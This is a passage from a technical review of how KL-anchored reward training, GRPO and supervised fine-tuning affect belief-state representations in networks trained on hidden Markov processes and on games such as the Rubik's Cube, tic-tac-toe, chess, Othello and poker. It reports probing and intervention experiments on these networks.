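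The formula also requires that the model control all the randomness being reweighted. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the model has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, so every policy has an expected reward of one half. Reweighting whole trajectories at β = 1 would raise the chance of success to 0.73, which no model can achieve because it can't influence the coin. The correct calculation averages over the coin first and then exponentiates. The single-decision formula has the expected reward in the exponent because the model doesn't choose the hidden state either. For a model that uses tools or talks to people, the reweighting applies to its own tokens but not to the replies.

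### Anchored training as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues argue that the anchored optimum is best understood as the result of Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood of some evidence given the text x, and their rescaled product is the posterior. To make this literal, they assume that rewards are never above zero and define an event with probability exp(r(x)) given x. For example, if r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training then amounts to variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior by minimising a divergence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for general β and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference as a whole.

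Filtering the base model's texts by reward specifies the imaginary author independently of the trained model, so it bears directly on whether that model is still a predictor. The rewards are first shifted so that the highest is zero. Each text drawn from the base model is then kept with probability exp(r(x)/β), and the texts that remain follow the anchored optimum exactly. A model at that optimum correctly predicts this filtered source, which depends only on the base model, the reward and β.

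In the two-state example, the tilt moved the belief in the first state from 0.5 to 0.65 without giving an observer any new evidence about the process. The correct estimate of what produced the earlier tokens is still 0.5, and 0.65 is correct only for the filtered source, in which sequences with more As are more common.

The interpretation also describes the optimum, not any particular network. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the given architecture may be unable to represent the posterior. They add that their account doesn't explain why, in practice, reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the base model during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading as a description of where training converges, but observes that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping early.

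The interpretation fails at β = 0. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to the best-scoring outputs, which in the arithmetic example means 75% "4" and 25% "four". At β = 0, any other split between the two scores just as well. The theory therefore predicts complete protection for every positive β and none at zero, but it would be strange for a real training run to change so abruptly.

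The derivation of π\* shows why results may look smoother in practice. Deviating from π\* lowers the objective by β KL(π ‖ π\*), so the pressure to preserve a preference is proportional to β. A model that always writes "4" and never "four" loses 0.012 points of reward at β = 0.04 and 0.0003 points at β = 0.001. Experiments are needed to determine whether training is precise enough to correct errors that small.

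## Experiments where the correct belief is known exactly

The theorems describe optimal outputs, but a trained network could fall short of the optimum or lose information that an optimal network could keep. Li and colleagues tested both possibilities on small networks pretrained on hidden Markov models, where they could calculate the belief, the reward-null kernel and the anchored optimum exactly. No other study appears to have applied reward training to a network pretrained on such a process. The closest studies are *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta and Leslie, 2025), which ran GRPO on transformers that had learned to track the state of a Rubik's Cube, and *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, which describes a recurrent network that came to encode beliefs while learning to estimate future reward.

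### Processes, networks and training

The main process, described above, is called separable because the task variable c and the nuisance variable f evolve independently. The task variable keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step and emits its own symbol with probability 0.85. In a slow variant, the nuisance variable changes on only 2% of steps. In the entangled process, one symbol equals the sum of c and f modulo three 85% of the time, and another equals c 75% of the time, so an observer needs a belief about f to interpret the sum.

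The team also used Mess3, with state 1 as one class and states 2 and 3 as the other. The only part of the belief that doesn't affect the reward is how the probability not assigned to state 1 is split between states 2 and 3. Changing that split always changes the next-token prediction, so Mess3 can't be used to test what happens to distinctions that don't affect that prediction.

The networks were four-layer transformers and two-layer GRUs. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) reads one token at a time and carries only a fixed-size state forward. Both kinds learned to predict streams of 64 tokens with occasional query tokens inserted, and ended pretraining within 0.0005 nats of the best possible loss. Linear probes recovered the belief more accurately from the pretrained networks than from an untrained network or from the last eight tokens alone.

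Post-training then updated all the weights for 5,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning used labels either from a demonstrator who knew the class and always named its one standard token, or from the best action given the belief. DPO learned from pairs of actions. GRPO compared eight sampled actions at a time, and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, also learned from samples. Another method followed the exact gradient of the expected reward over all actions, which removes sampling noise. The researchers varied the anchor strength β, including β = 0. They recorded their criteria and predictions before each batch of runs, and two predictions were wrong.

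The network's one-token decisions are never fed back to it as input, so training can't change which histories it receives. In a task with many steps, training would change them, and Li and colleagues leave open what would then happen to the belief state.

### Estimating representation, use and variance

To measure how well the activations represent the exact belief, the researchers express that belief as coordinates along the kernel and fit a least-squares probe to predict those coordinates from the activations at the query. They first whiten the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance, and they don't penalize large probe weights, so shrinking a direction can't by itself lower the score. They test each probe on held-out sequences.

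Measuring use requires an intervention, so the team built 16,384 pairs of twin histories. In a separable process, twins have the same task symbols but independently drawn nuisance symbols. In Mess3, one twin has C wherever the other has B. The belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) after A, B and (0.355, 0.052, 0.593) after A, C. The probability of state 1 is the same in both, so every action has the same expected reward. Any difference between the network's outputs for two twins is therefore a response to something that does not affect the reward. The team measured use as the average size of that difference in the actions' log-probabilities, which requires no probe.

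To calculate the variance share, the researchers regress the activations on the full belief, then divide the variance that the kernel coordinates explain by the total.

The team also measures how training changes preferences between equally rewarded tokens. For each history, it compares the log-odds of the two tokens in the favoured class before and after training, then fits a line across histories. A slope of 1 with no offset means every history kept its base preference. A slope of 0 means the preference no longer depends on the history, and a slope above 1 means training exaggerated the differences between histories.

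### Results after 5,000 steps

The table gives results for transformers on the main process, averaged over three pretrained models. Every figure except the slope is a ratio to the base model's value. In the first five rows, every token is also an action, so the base model has preferences among equally rewarded actions. In the last row, the actions are new tokens, so the base model has no preferences among them.

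| Training | Effect on decision | Slope | Visible part recoverable | Invisible part recoverable | Variance share | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | mildly rescaled |
| Exact gradient or GRPO variant, β = 0.3 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.37–0.41 | rescaled |
| Exact gradient or GRPO at β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.78–0.92 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 | rescaled |
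| GRPO or REINFORCE, β = 0 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.43–0.59 | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.07–0.10 | rerouted |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.22 | – | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.03–0.13 | rerouted |
| New action tokens, several objectives | none | – | 0.94–0.99 | 0.57–0.88 | 0.001–0.07 | rescaled to near zero |

(The GRPO variant in the second row, called Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.)

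The visible part stayed above 0.9 of its base value in every transformer run without weight decay, even where its share of the variance had fallen a thousandfold. The kernel's share of the variance fell below a tenth of its base value in 172 post-trained networks, and the kernel kept at least 0.9 of its recoverability in 153 of them. The team also applied the rescaling theorem directly to trained networks, shrinking the kernel's directions to a tenth of their size and compensating in the weights that receive them. This changed the variance share by a factor of 20 to 100, while the probe score and the effect of interventions stayed the same to numerical precision.

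Supervised fine-tuning and training on a strongly anchored reward can perform equally well through very different computations. Anchored training with exact gradients at β = 1 reached an average reward of 0.691, and a supervised run reached 0.693. The anchored network's decisions responded to the nuisance variable as strongly as before (1.00), while the supervised network's response fell to 0.15. Yet a probe still recovered the visible part of the variable from the supervised network at 0.98, and the network's next-token forecasts still responded to the same twin exchange at 0.56 of the base level. Erasure of the information therefore does not explain the weaker response in the supervised network's decisions.

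The invisible part eroded more than the visible part, and the erosion was roughly in line with how far the policy had moved from the base model. Most of the erosion happened in the first 300 steps. With the exact gradient and an anchor of β = 0.04, the level then held for 50,000 steps. Without an anchor, it kept falling slowly, from 0.77 to 0.63. Li and colleagues attribute this to drift in weights that several computations share.

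Eight other combinations of process and architecture gave the same contrast. The kernel remained recoverable at 0.97 or more in all 144 anchored runs, and supervised fine-tuning rerouted in all 48 of its runs.

The trained networks also came close enough to the anchored optimum to confirm its finer predictions. With one action per class, the changes in output probability matched predictions to within 0.001 at all three anchor strengths. The networks departed from the optimum only below β = 0.1, where the kernel's share of the output variance levelled off near 0.01 instead of continuing to fall. This happened because they stopped widening the gap between good and bad classes once this could no longer increase the reward.

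### The collapse without an anchor

Since the unanchored objective is indifferent between equally rewarded tokens, the outcome depends on how training moves. Policy-gradient training raises a token's logit (the number that the softmax function converts into a probability) in proportion to the token's current probability times its advantage. Suppose two correct tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 and both have an advantage of 0.3. Their logits then rise in proportion to 0.12 and 0.06, and the gap widens. If p is the probability of the class, A its advantage and d the log-odds between its two tokens, the push on d is

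p A tanh(d/2),

which has the same sign as d whenever the advantage is positive.

If each history had its own parameters, training would thus exaggerate whatever preference the base model had after that history. Li and colleagues predicted in advance that unanchored training would do this, with a slope above 1. An experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) supports the prediction in a simpler setting. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO without an anchor to train a policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct. The policy had a separate logit for each output and no histories. When one correct output was the most likely at the start, it came to dominate in all five runs. When the three correct outputs started equally likely, the one that came to dominate could differ between runs, which Lochab and colleagues attribute to chance differences in how often training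 samples each output.

The transformers' slope first rose above 1, as predicted, but then fell to 0.43 under GRPO and 0.12 under the exact gradient. The transformers also came to strongly prefer one token in each class after every history, with an offset of 4.6 nats under GRPO and 6.1 under the exact gradient. If the base model gives a token a probability within its class of 0.88 after one history and 0.12 after another, or log-odds of 2 and −2, a slope of 0.43 and an offset of 4.6 change those probabilities to 0.996 and 0.977. The log-odds still depend on the history, which is why the table shows an effect on the decision of 0.53 to 0.67, but the token the model picks almost never does.

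This happens because histories share parameters. In the main process the two nuisance symbols are interchangeable, so every history that favours one token of a class has a matching history that favours the other. If two such histories have log-odds of 1 and −1, their pushes, apart from the common factor p A, are 0.46 and −0.46, which cancel in any parameter that affects both equally. If a small asymmetry in the network then raises both log-odds by 0.1, the pushes become 0.50 and −0.42, leaving a net push of 0.08 in the direction of the asymmetry. The common shift therefore reinforces itself and grows exponentially.

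This common shift competes with the exaggeration of each history's own preference until the policy nearly always picks the best class. At that point, the class no longer has an advantage over the policy's average, and both pushes vanish. The history-specific push depends on features that combine the belief about c with the belief about f. The base transformers have little variance in these features on the main process, where c and f are independent. The team calculates that the common shift's initial growth rate is about 10,000 times higher than that of the history-specific push, so the common shift dominates before the reward stops improving.

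Several controls support this account:

- The exact gradient has no sampling noise and collapses more completely than GRPO. Sampling noise is therefore not necessary for this collapse.
- Training only the final output layer, with everything below it fixed, produced no collapse within 5,000 steps. Training the rest of the network with a separate output layer did, so the shift must enter the shared representation.
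- Low-rank adapters, which restrict training to a small set of added weights, collapsed in nine of nine runs. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth only delayed the process.

The winning token was nearly always settled before post-training began. The team repeated the unanchored runs with eight random seeds for each of three pretrained models, using both GRPO and the exact gradient, and all 48 runs collapsed. In 17 of the 18 combinations of pretrained model, class and method, all eight seeds ended on the same token. That token matched the one the base model preferred on average in only five of nine cases, about what would be expected by chance. Lochab and colleagues, in contrast, found that an initial lead decided the winner.

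### Why Mess3 and the entangled process vary

In the entangled process and Mess3, the common shift initially grows only 10 to 50 times as fast as the history-specific change. Neither reliably dominates before the reward stops improving, and small differences between pretrained models can determine the result. The slope rises in every case during the first 300 steps, then the outcomes diverge.

In the entangled process, six post-training seeds of one pretrained model all ended with slopes between 1.93 and 2.04 and almost no common shift, so post-training had roughly doubled the base model's preferences in log-odds. The other two pretrained models also ended with slopes above 1, but with a common shift of about one nat. In Mess3, two models ended with exaggerated preferences, while the third ended with a slope below 1 and a common shift of 2.6 to 2.8 nats.

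Final slopes differed by at most 0.26 between seeds of the same pretrained model, but across pretrained models they ranged from 1.09 to 2.04 in the entangled process and from 0.66 to 1.38 in Mess3. Two base models with nearly identical prediction loss can respond to the same reward in opposite ways, so the reward and the training method alone don't determine the outcome. Three models per process are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

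### How weak an anchor is enough

In trained networks, the anchor stopped preventing collapse before β reached zero. Under GRPO, the networks switched from keeping the base model's preferences to collapsing at a threshold somewhere between β = 0.02 and β = 0.003. Earlier recipes used β = 0.04, which is above this threshold, and β = 0.001, which is below it. The threshold may differ in other settings because the effect of β depends on the size of the reward, and because the team measured the outcome after a fixed number of steps.

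Although a model loses little reward by ignoring its old preferences, an anchor as weak as β = 0.04 can undo the collapse because histories share parameters. For a single history, the anchor's corrective push is tiny once one token has almost all the probability, because the softmax barely responds there. But after a shift common to all histories, the odds stay closer to even where the base model strongly disfavoured the winning token, so the push there remains substantial. This correction acts on the shared parameters that make the collapse possible, so it reduces the shift for all histories.

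The representation shows no comparable change at the threshold, since the recoverability of the invisible part and the kernel's variance share both change smoothly with β. Among runs that had moved equally far from the base model, at a KL of 0.38, the invisible part was about as recoverable without an anchor (0.86 to 0.87) as with one (0.82 to 0.94), but the unanchored policies had already lost more of their base preferences than any anchored policy. KL from the base model therefore indicates fairly well what the network still represents, but poorly what its decisions depend on.

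### When an old probe fails

In these experiments, reusing the base model's probe would have wrongly suggested that training had damaged the information. Under an anchor of β = 0.04, the subspace of the residual stream that carries the kernel rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. The base model's probe failed on the trained network, but a newly fitted probe showed that the information was intact.

Interventions have the same weakness if they rely on a subspace found in the base model. Exchanging activations between twins within that subspace transferred 0.78 to 0.88 of the full difference between their outputs, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 when the subspace was refitted on the trained model.

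### Erasure under weight decay

None of the standard runs erased anything, so the researchers looked for conditions that would. They trained ten times longer and added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under the usual rule for their optimizer, a weight decay of 1 at the standard learning rate multiplies each weight by 0.99997 per step. Over 50,000 steps, a weight that received no other updates would shrink to about 22% of its original size.

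Under this pressure, supervised fine-tuning reduced the recoverability of the invisible part to 0.001 of the base model's value. The drop came late, with 0.69 of that value left after 10,000 steps and 0.30 after 30,000. Runs with new action tokens ended between 0.005 and 0.012. Because the probe compensates for simple shrinkage, values this low mean that the invisible part was no longer linearly readable at any scale.

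With an anchor of β = 0.04, the same decay left both the visible part and the slope at 0.99. 0.64 of the invisible part survived, although the anchored decision doesn't require it, and adding a next-token loss at ordinary positions raised this to 0.79. These long runs used one seed each, so the large differences between objectives are more reliable than the exact values.

Li and colleagues conclude that erasure depends on whether any term of the objective requires the distinction. This fits the results for the invisible part better than those for the visible part. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the visible part at the decision either, but 0.90 of it remained after the decay, and 0.73 to 0.91 remained in the runs with new action tokens.

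One plausible explanation is that the visible part is much easier to compute. If an observer starts with no information about the nuisance state, one nuisance symbol shifts belief between the first two nuisance states but leaves the probability of the third at one third. Seeing the same symbol twice lowers that probability to 0.24, and seeing two different symbols raises it to 0.57. The invisible part of the kernel tracks the third state, so a network has to compare symbols across time to maintain it, but it can get much of the visible part from a recent symbol alone.

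"Erased" here also means unreadable by a linear probe, so a distinction that survived only in a nonlinear code would count as erased. Further training gave no sign of such a code. With all weights adjustable, the decayed networks took 934 to 1,143 steps to relearn the nuisance variable, compared with 429 for a network trained from scratch.

### Recurrent networks

A transformer can change what it computes at the query while leaving other positions largely alone, whereas a GRU uses a single state for both the decision and all later predictions. The team therefore expected the GRU to retain more of the information the decision didn't need. This was their other failed prediction, as the GRU lost more of that information throughout the sequence, not only at the query. In the slow process, under objectives that don't need the kernel, 0.14 to 0.53 of the invisible part remained recoverable from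 the GRU at ordinary positions, compared with 0.79 to 0.95 in the transformer.

Sharing one state also makes protection stronger. With an anchor and weight decay, the GRU kept all of the invisible part (0.99 to 1.02), while the transformer kept 0.64. The anchored decision has to match the base model's preferences, which depend on the current nuisance belief. A GRU can keep that belief accurate only by carrying all of it forward from step to step. Adding a next-token loss also restored the invisible part in the GRU to between 0.96 and 0.99, and it weakened the unanchored collapse in all six runs. With the same loss, all 12 transformer runs on the separable processes still collapsed.

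The GRU also allows a direct test of whether a network uses a distinction to update its belief. The researchers swapped the kernel component of the state between twins at an ordinary position, let the network read on, and compared the change in its later forecasts with the change that exact Bayesian updating would produce. The pretrained GRU matched the Bayesian result almost exactly, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.04. After supervised fine-tuning, its use of the invisible part fell to about 0.01 of the base, although a probe at the same positions still recovered 0.53 to 0.65. A probe alone would therefore not have shown that the network no longer used this information in its updates.

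In the entangled process, the GRU's use of the kernel stayed between 0.75 and 1.13 under every objective, as expected from the filter-closure argument. A reward can therefore preserve more of the belief than it depends on when the process entangles the part it depends on with the rest.

### The cost of relearning

A smaller variance share does not hurt the trained network's performance, but it makes the information harder for a new component to learn to use. To measure this, Li and colleagues froze each post-trained network, trained a new linear readout on a task that depends on the nuisance variable, and counted the steps until the readout reached 95% of the attainable reward.

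| Network beneath the new readout | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Base model | 154–244 |
| After anchored training | 233–432 |
| After unanchored reward, or with new action tokens | 943–1,932, or more than 2,000 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | more than 2,000 |

The number of steps rose as the remaining nuisance variance fell, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Plain gradient descent would explain this. A readout weight changes in proportion to the size of the activations it receives, and each change affects the output in proportion to that size again, so the speed of learning along a direction is proportional to the variance along it. If the activations shrink to a tenth of their original size, learning is a hundred times slower.

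Where the variance had fallen two-hundredfold, a probe could still recover the nuisance belief with an R² of 0.93, but the new readout learned no faster than it did on an untrained network. The low variance slows further training but not a least-squares probe, which solves for its weights in one calculation. After post-training on a narrow reward, the discarded distinctions may therefore still be present but take as long to put to use as if the model had never learned them.

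## Games and puzzles: board states before and after reward training

Games have a much larger hidden state than these small processes, and it is still known exactly. A direct test would take a transformer trained only on lists of moves, train it further with a reward for winning, then fit a new board probe and repeat the interventions. No published study appears to have done all of this for Othello, chess or mazes, but several have done part of it.

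### World models and reward training on the Rubik's Cube

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues trained transformers on the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has 24 coloured squares and about 3.67 million possible states. A later version of the study adds the standard 3×3×3 cube. Each training text lists the colours of a scrambled cube and then the moves of an optimal solution. The text doesn't show the cube after each move, so the network has to infer those states.

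The study compares three recipes. The first trains the network only to predict the next move. The second trains it to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence, then trains it on solutions. The third trains on both objectives at once. After each recipe, the study applies GRPO with eight sampled attempts per scrambled cube, a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise, and an anchor of β = 0.01.

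To measure the world model, the researchers fitted a linear probe for each square to read its colour from the activations partway through a solution. To test whether the network used this information, they removed the probe directions for the cube's actual colours and added those for a different cube until the probes' outputs matched the new cube. The two cubes were equally far from being solved and had no good moves in common. An edit succeeded if the network's next move was a good one for the new cube. Probes were more accurate and edits succeeded more often in networks trained to predict the state, whether first or jointly.

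They also did better after GRPO. The researchers split the training data in half and compared further supervised training with GRPO on the second half. These are the percentages of 3×3×3 test cubes that the networks solved.

| Recipe | First half only | Both halves, supervised | First half, then GRPO on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| State prediction first | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
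| Both objectives at once | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

GRPO added 2.2 points to the first recipe, 4.4 to the second and 3.9 to the third.

The researchers also trained 41 networks for each cube, varying only the amount of state prediction before the training on solutions. Probe accuracy before GRPO correlated with the gain from GRPO at r = 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. On the small cube, the excluded networks solved at most 2% of cubes, which left GRPO almost nothing to reward. On the large cube, they had the most room to improve.

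The correlation doesn't show how a better world model helps. Networks with more accurate probes also solved more cubes before GRPO began, and a higher starting success rate helps by itself because a group of eight failures gives GRPO no training signal. The best small-cube network had an average success rate of 0.129 before GRPO. If every attempt succeeded with that probability, 67% of groups would contain both a success and a failure. At 0.0001, the rate without any state prediction, fewer than one group in a thousand would.

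The study also doesn't show what GRPO did to the world model. Gupta and colleagues write that GRPO inherits the world model built in pretraining, but they report probes only for networks that had not yet gone through GRPO. Their results show that a good world model helps reward training, but not whether the world model survives that training. Refitting the probes after GRPO would fill this gap, but the cube would still be an easy case. A cube counts as solved only when every square is right, so nearly everything in its state bears on the reward. The harder question is whether the parts of a world model that the reward ignores also survive.

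### Tic-tac-toe before and after GRPO

The closest published before-and-after test uses tic-tac-toe. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train small instruction-tuned language models to name a legal move or the best move for a given board. The models found a best move for 0.4 to 8.0% of boards before this training, even with the required answer format imposed, and for 27 to 76% afterwards.

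Reward training hardly changed the information that probes could recover. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers fitted classifiers to middle-layer activations before and after training and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 1.000 both times on three properties: whose turn it is, how far the game has progressed, and whether the board can arise in a legal game. Scores on harder properties, including the strategic situation (such as having to block the opponent) and the board's symmetry class, also barely changed. One went from 0.861 to 0.856, another from 0.686 to 0.684, and a third remained at 0.70.

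The properties did change in prominence. Nagar and Tan projected the activations onto a two-dimensional map and measured how cleanly each property separated along its main axis. The statistic fell from 5,285 to 316 for whose turn it is and rose from 274 to 2,330 for game progress. A probe still recovered the turn perfectly, although someone looking only at the map might have concluded that the model had largely lost track of it. This resembles the rescaling seen in the small networks.

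The team also looked for where the trained model turns the board into a move. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced the activations at the answer position for one board with those for the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model then chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This locates the decision in the trained model, but it doesn't compare how much the model relied on the board before and after GRPO.

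A more basic limit is that the prompt describes the board, so the model can read the position from the text, and reward training can hardly remove information that every prompt supplies. But a network given only a list of Othello moves has to compute which discs each move flips, and it could stop doing so if its training didn't require the result.

### Chess models trained on puzzles

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games written as moves. They then fine-tuned the networks on puzzles to write out several possible continuations before committing to one. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move matched the puzzle's solution.

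The analysis covers move probabilities and the structure of the written continuations. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5% into the network's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. GRPO did not sharpen the probabilities uniformly, which would mean raising them to the same power in every position and rescaling.

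After GRPO, the networks solved more of the test positions on the first try. These positions did not occur in training, so the networks must still have extracted from the moves whatever the solutions depended on. It is unknown whether they still represented the rest of the board. A pawn that plays no part in the winning tactic could disappear from the activations without reducing the reward. Shen and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test for this without repeating the training.

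*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) followed a chess-playing language model from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and examined the reasoning it wrote. When the model was fine-tuned only on best moves, reinforcement learning led to strong play, but the written reasoning didn't match the chosen move. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to comparable play with consistent reasoning. The mismatch is a reason not to use a model's written account of the board in place of a probe.

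### Fine-tuning without a reward

The nearest substitute for the missing experiment is a study that fine-tunes a trained network on a new task with supervised labels. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained to predict Othello moves use the board state when they learn a new task. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small labelled sample, and repeated this with many labellings. If the network uses the board state to learn the task, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and its answers for different positions should be unrelated.

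The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves gave the network no tendency to generalise by board position, even though about 90% of its top predictions were legal.

The networks tended to confuse positions that have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. In randomly played games, two such positions give the same forecast for the next move and differ only in later forecasts. The networks were therefore blurring distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction. In the small networks, this kind of distinction also eroded most after reward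 training.

This is consistent with the success of linear probes on Othello boards. Activations can contain the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and a small set of labelled games doesn't determine which of these the network generalises from. So even when a probe can read the board, the board may have little influence on what the network learns next.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training of an Othello network with myopic training, in which errors in later predictions can't adjust what the network computes at earlier positions. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network. That network also predicted moves less well, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the result supports the view that much of the pressure to represent the board comes from later predictions.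 Rewarding one isolated move would not create that pressure.

Planning puzzles allow a similar test in a full-sized language model. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to write plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by air. The training plans were either random valid actions or optimal solutions. The prompt gave only the starting state and the goal, so the model had to track the states in between.

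Linear probes separated valid next actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 1.0 from the middle layers on. They recovered only part of the state itself. In the block puzzles, they always identified whether the robot arm was empty but often failed to identify which block was on which. This difference may partly come from label imbalance, since any particular pair of blocks is rarely stacked.

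The models' output probabilities depended heavily on the plans used in training. The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model ranked every valid action above every invalid one. Models trained on random actions did so in 80% of block puzzles and 82% of delivery puzzles. Models trained on optimal plans did so in 9% and 4%, although probes could still separate valid from invalid actions using their activations. Reward training also favours good actions over merely valid ones, so it might likewise make outputs a poor guide to which actions are valid while leaving that information in the activations.

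Neither study can settle how reward training affects a network's representation of the board. Vafa and colleagues measured how a network generalises from new labels, not how much of its board representation remains after it has learned to win. Emami and colleagues compared kinds of training data, and their fine-tuning still trained the network to predict every token in the plan. The effects of reward training also cannot be inferred from supervised results, because supervised fine-tuning and anchored reward affected the small networks' decisions so differently.

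### How much a board probe proves

A probe score must also mean the same thing before and after reward training. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, the best score achievable from some simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the full input. A score in the range between them, the headroom, can show that the network has computed something more than the simple description provides.

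For Othello, Garg compared the probes with a baseline that records which player placed each disc but ignores flips. This baseline predicts 80% of squares correctly. The original linear probe, for black, white and empty, scored only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for the current player's discs and the opponent's scored 99% against a baseline of 81%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The second probe therefore still supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board.

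The floor and ceiling also depend on the positions tested. In an experiment where both could be calculated exactly, Garg moved a network to a new type of data that contained less information about the target. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The lower R² was therefore not evidence of a damaged representation. A network trained to win at Othello would play different games from its base model, so if researchers tested each network on its own games, the probe score could change even if the representation did not. Testing both networks on the same games avoids this.

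A high score still doesn't show that the network uses the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games with various datasets and objectives. On ordinary test games, the best network proposed legal moves 99.98% of the time. They then had each network play against an adversary that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The adversary provoked illegal moves from all 24 networks, and succeeded in 97% of games against one trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games.

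A second adversary chose the moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network chose its moves from the board the probe reads, this attack should have been effective. Against the same network, it succeeded in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves. Of the illegal moves it provoked, 86% were also illegal on the board the probe read. In those cases, the activations contained enough of the board to rule out the move, but the network still made it. Training the network and the probe together brought almost no improvement.

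Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board plays little or no causal role in most of their networks. They also find that the change in activations that would improve the probe is nearly at right angles to the change that would improve next-token prediction. But they probe only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move, whereas the successful interventions on Othello-GPT changed the board representation partway through the computation. A network could use the board in its middle layers and still carry an unused copy of it in the last layer, so the chess result doesn't rule out an earlier causal role.

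Their results also show why legal play is a poor measure of whether a network has kept its representation of the board. The networks trained on large sets of human games withstood the attacks best, apparently because they steered the game towards familiar positions. When the game began with 60 random moves, the first adversary's success rate against the network trained on 16 million human games rose from about 38% to 86%. Similarly, a network that has learned to win through reward training may visit fewer kinds of position and make fewer illegal moves without representing the board any better.

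### Poker and the partly hidden board

In chess and Othello, the moves determine the position. In poker, a player doesn't know the opponents' cards, so the world model has to be a probability distribution, as it is in the hidden Markov processes. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They then probed it for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, which follows from the visible cards, and for equity, an estimate of the player's chance of winning when the opponents' cards are hidden.

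A linear probe identified the hand rank about 80% of the time, and a probe with one extra layer did so about 98% of the time. The 98% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a nonlinear probe might compute the rank from the cards by itself. Predicted equity correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, or about 35% of the variance. The signal was strongest in the early layers and faded towards the output. Kamel and colleagues connect this to belief states, but equity is a single number, and a belief about the opponents' cards contains much more information.

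That difference would make poker a useful test of reward training. Suppose one player thinks an opponent is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a hopeless one. Another is certain that the opponent holds a hand that the next card will either complete or ruin, with equal probability. Both players have an equity of one half, so the difference between their beliefs is reward-null for a final bet made now. After the next card, the second player knows who will win, but the first still doesn't. Training on winnings over whole hands would therefore favor a network that keeps this distinction, while training only on single final bets would not. The poker network had no reward training, so its probes provide only a baseline for this comparison.

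## Belief states in language models before and after post-training

No one can write down the process that produced a language model's training text, so researchers can't compute the correct belief about it. Instead, they either prompt the model with a sequence from a synthetic process, for which they know the correct belief, or look in the activations for structure that resembles a belief about real text.

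### Beliefs inferred from the prompt

The small networks learned a single process during pretraining and stored its probabilities in their weights, but a language model can learn a process from the prompt alone. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave pretrained language models long samples from hidden Markov models, and the language models' predictions approached the theoretical optimum.

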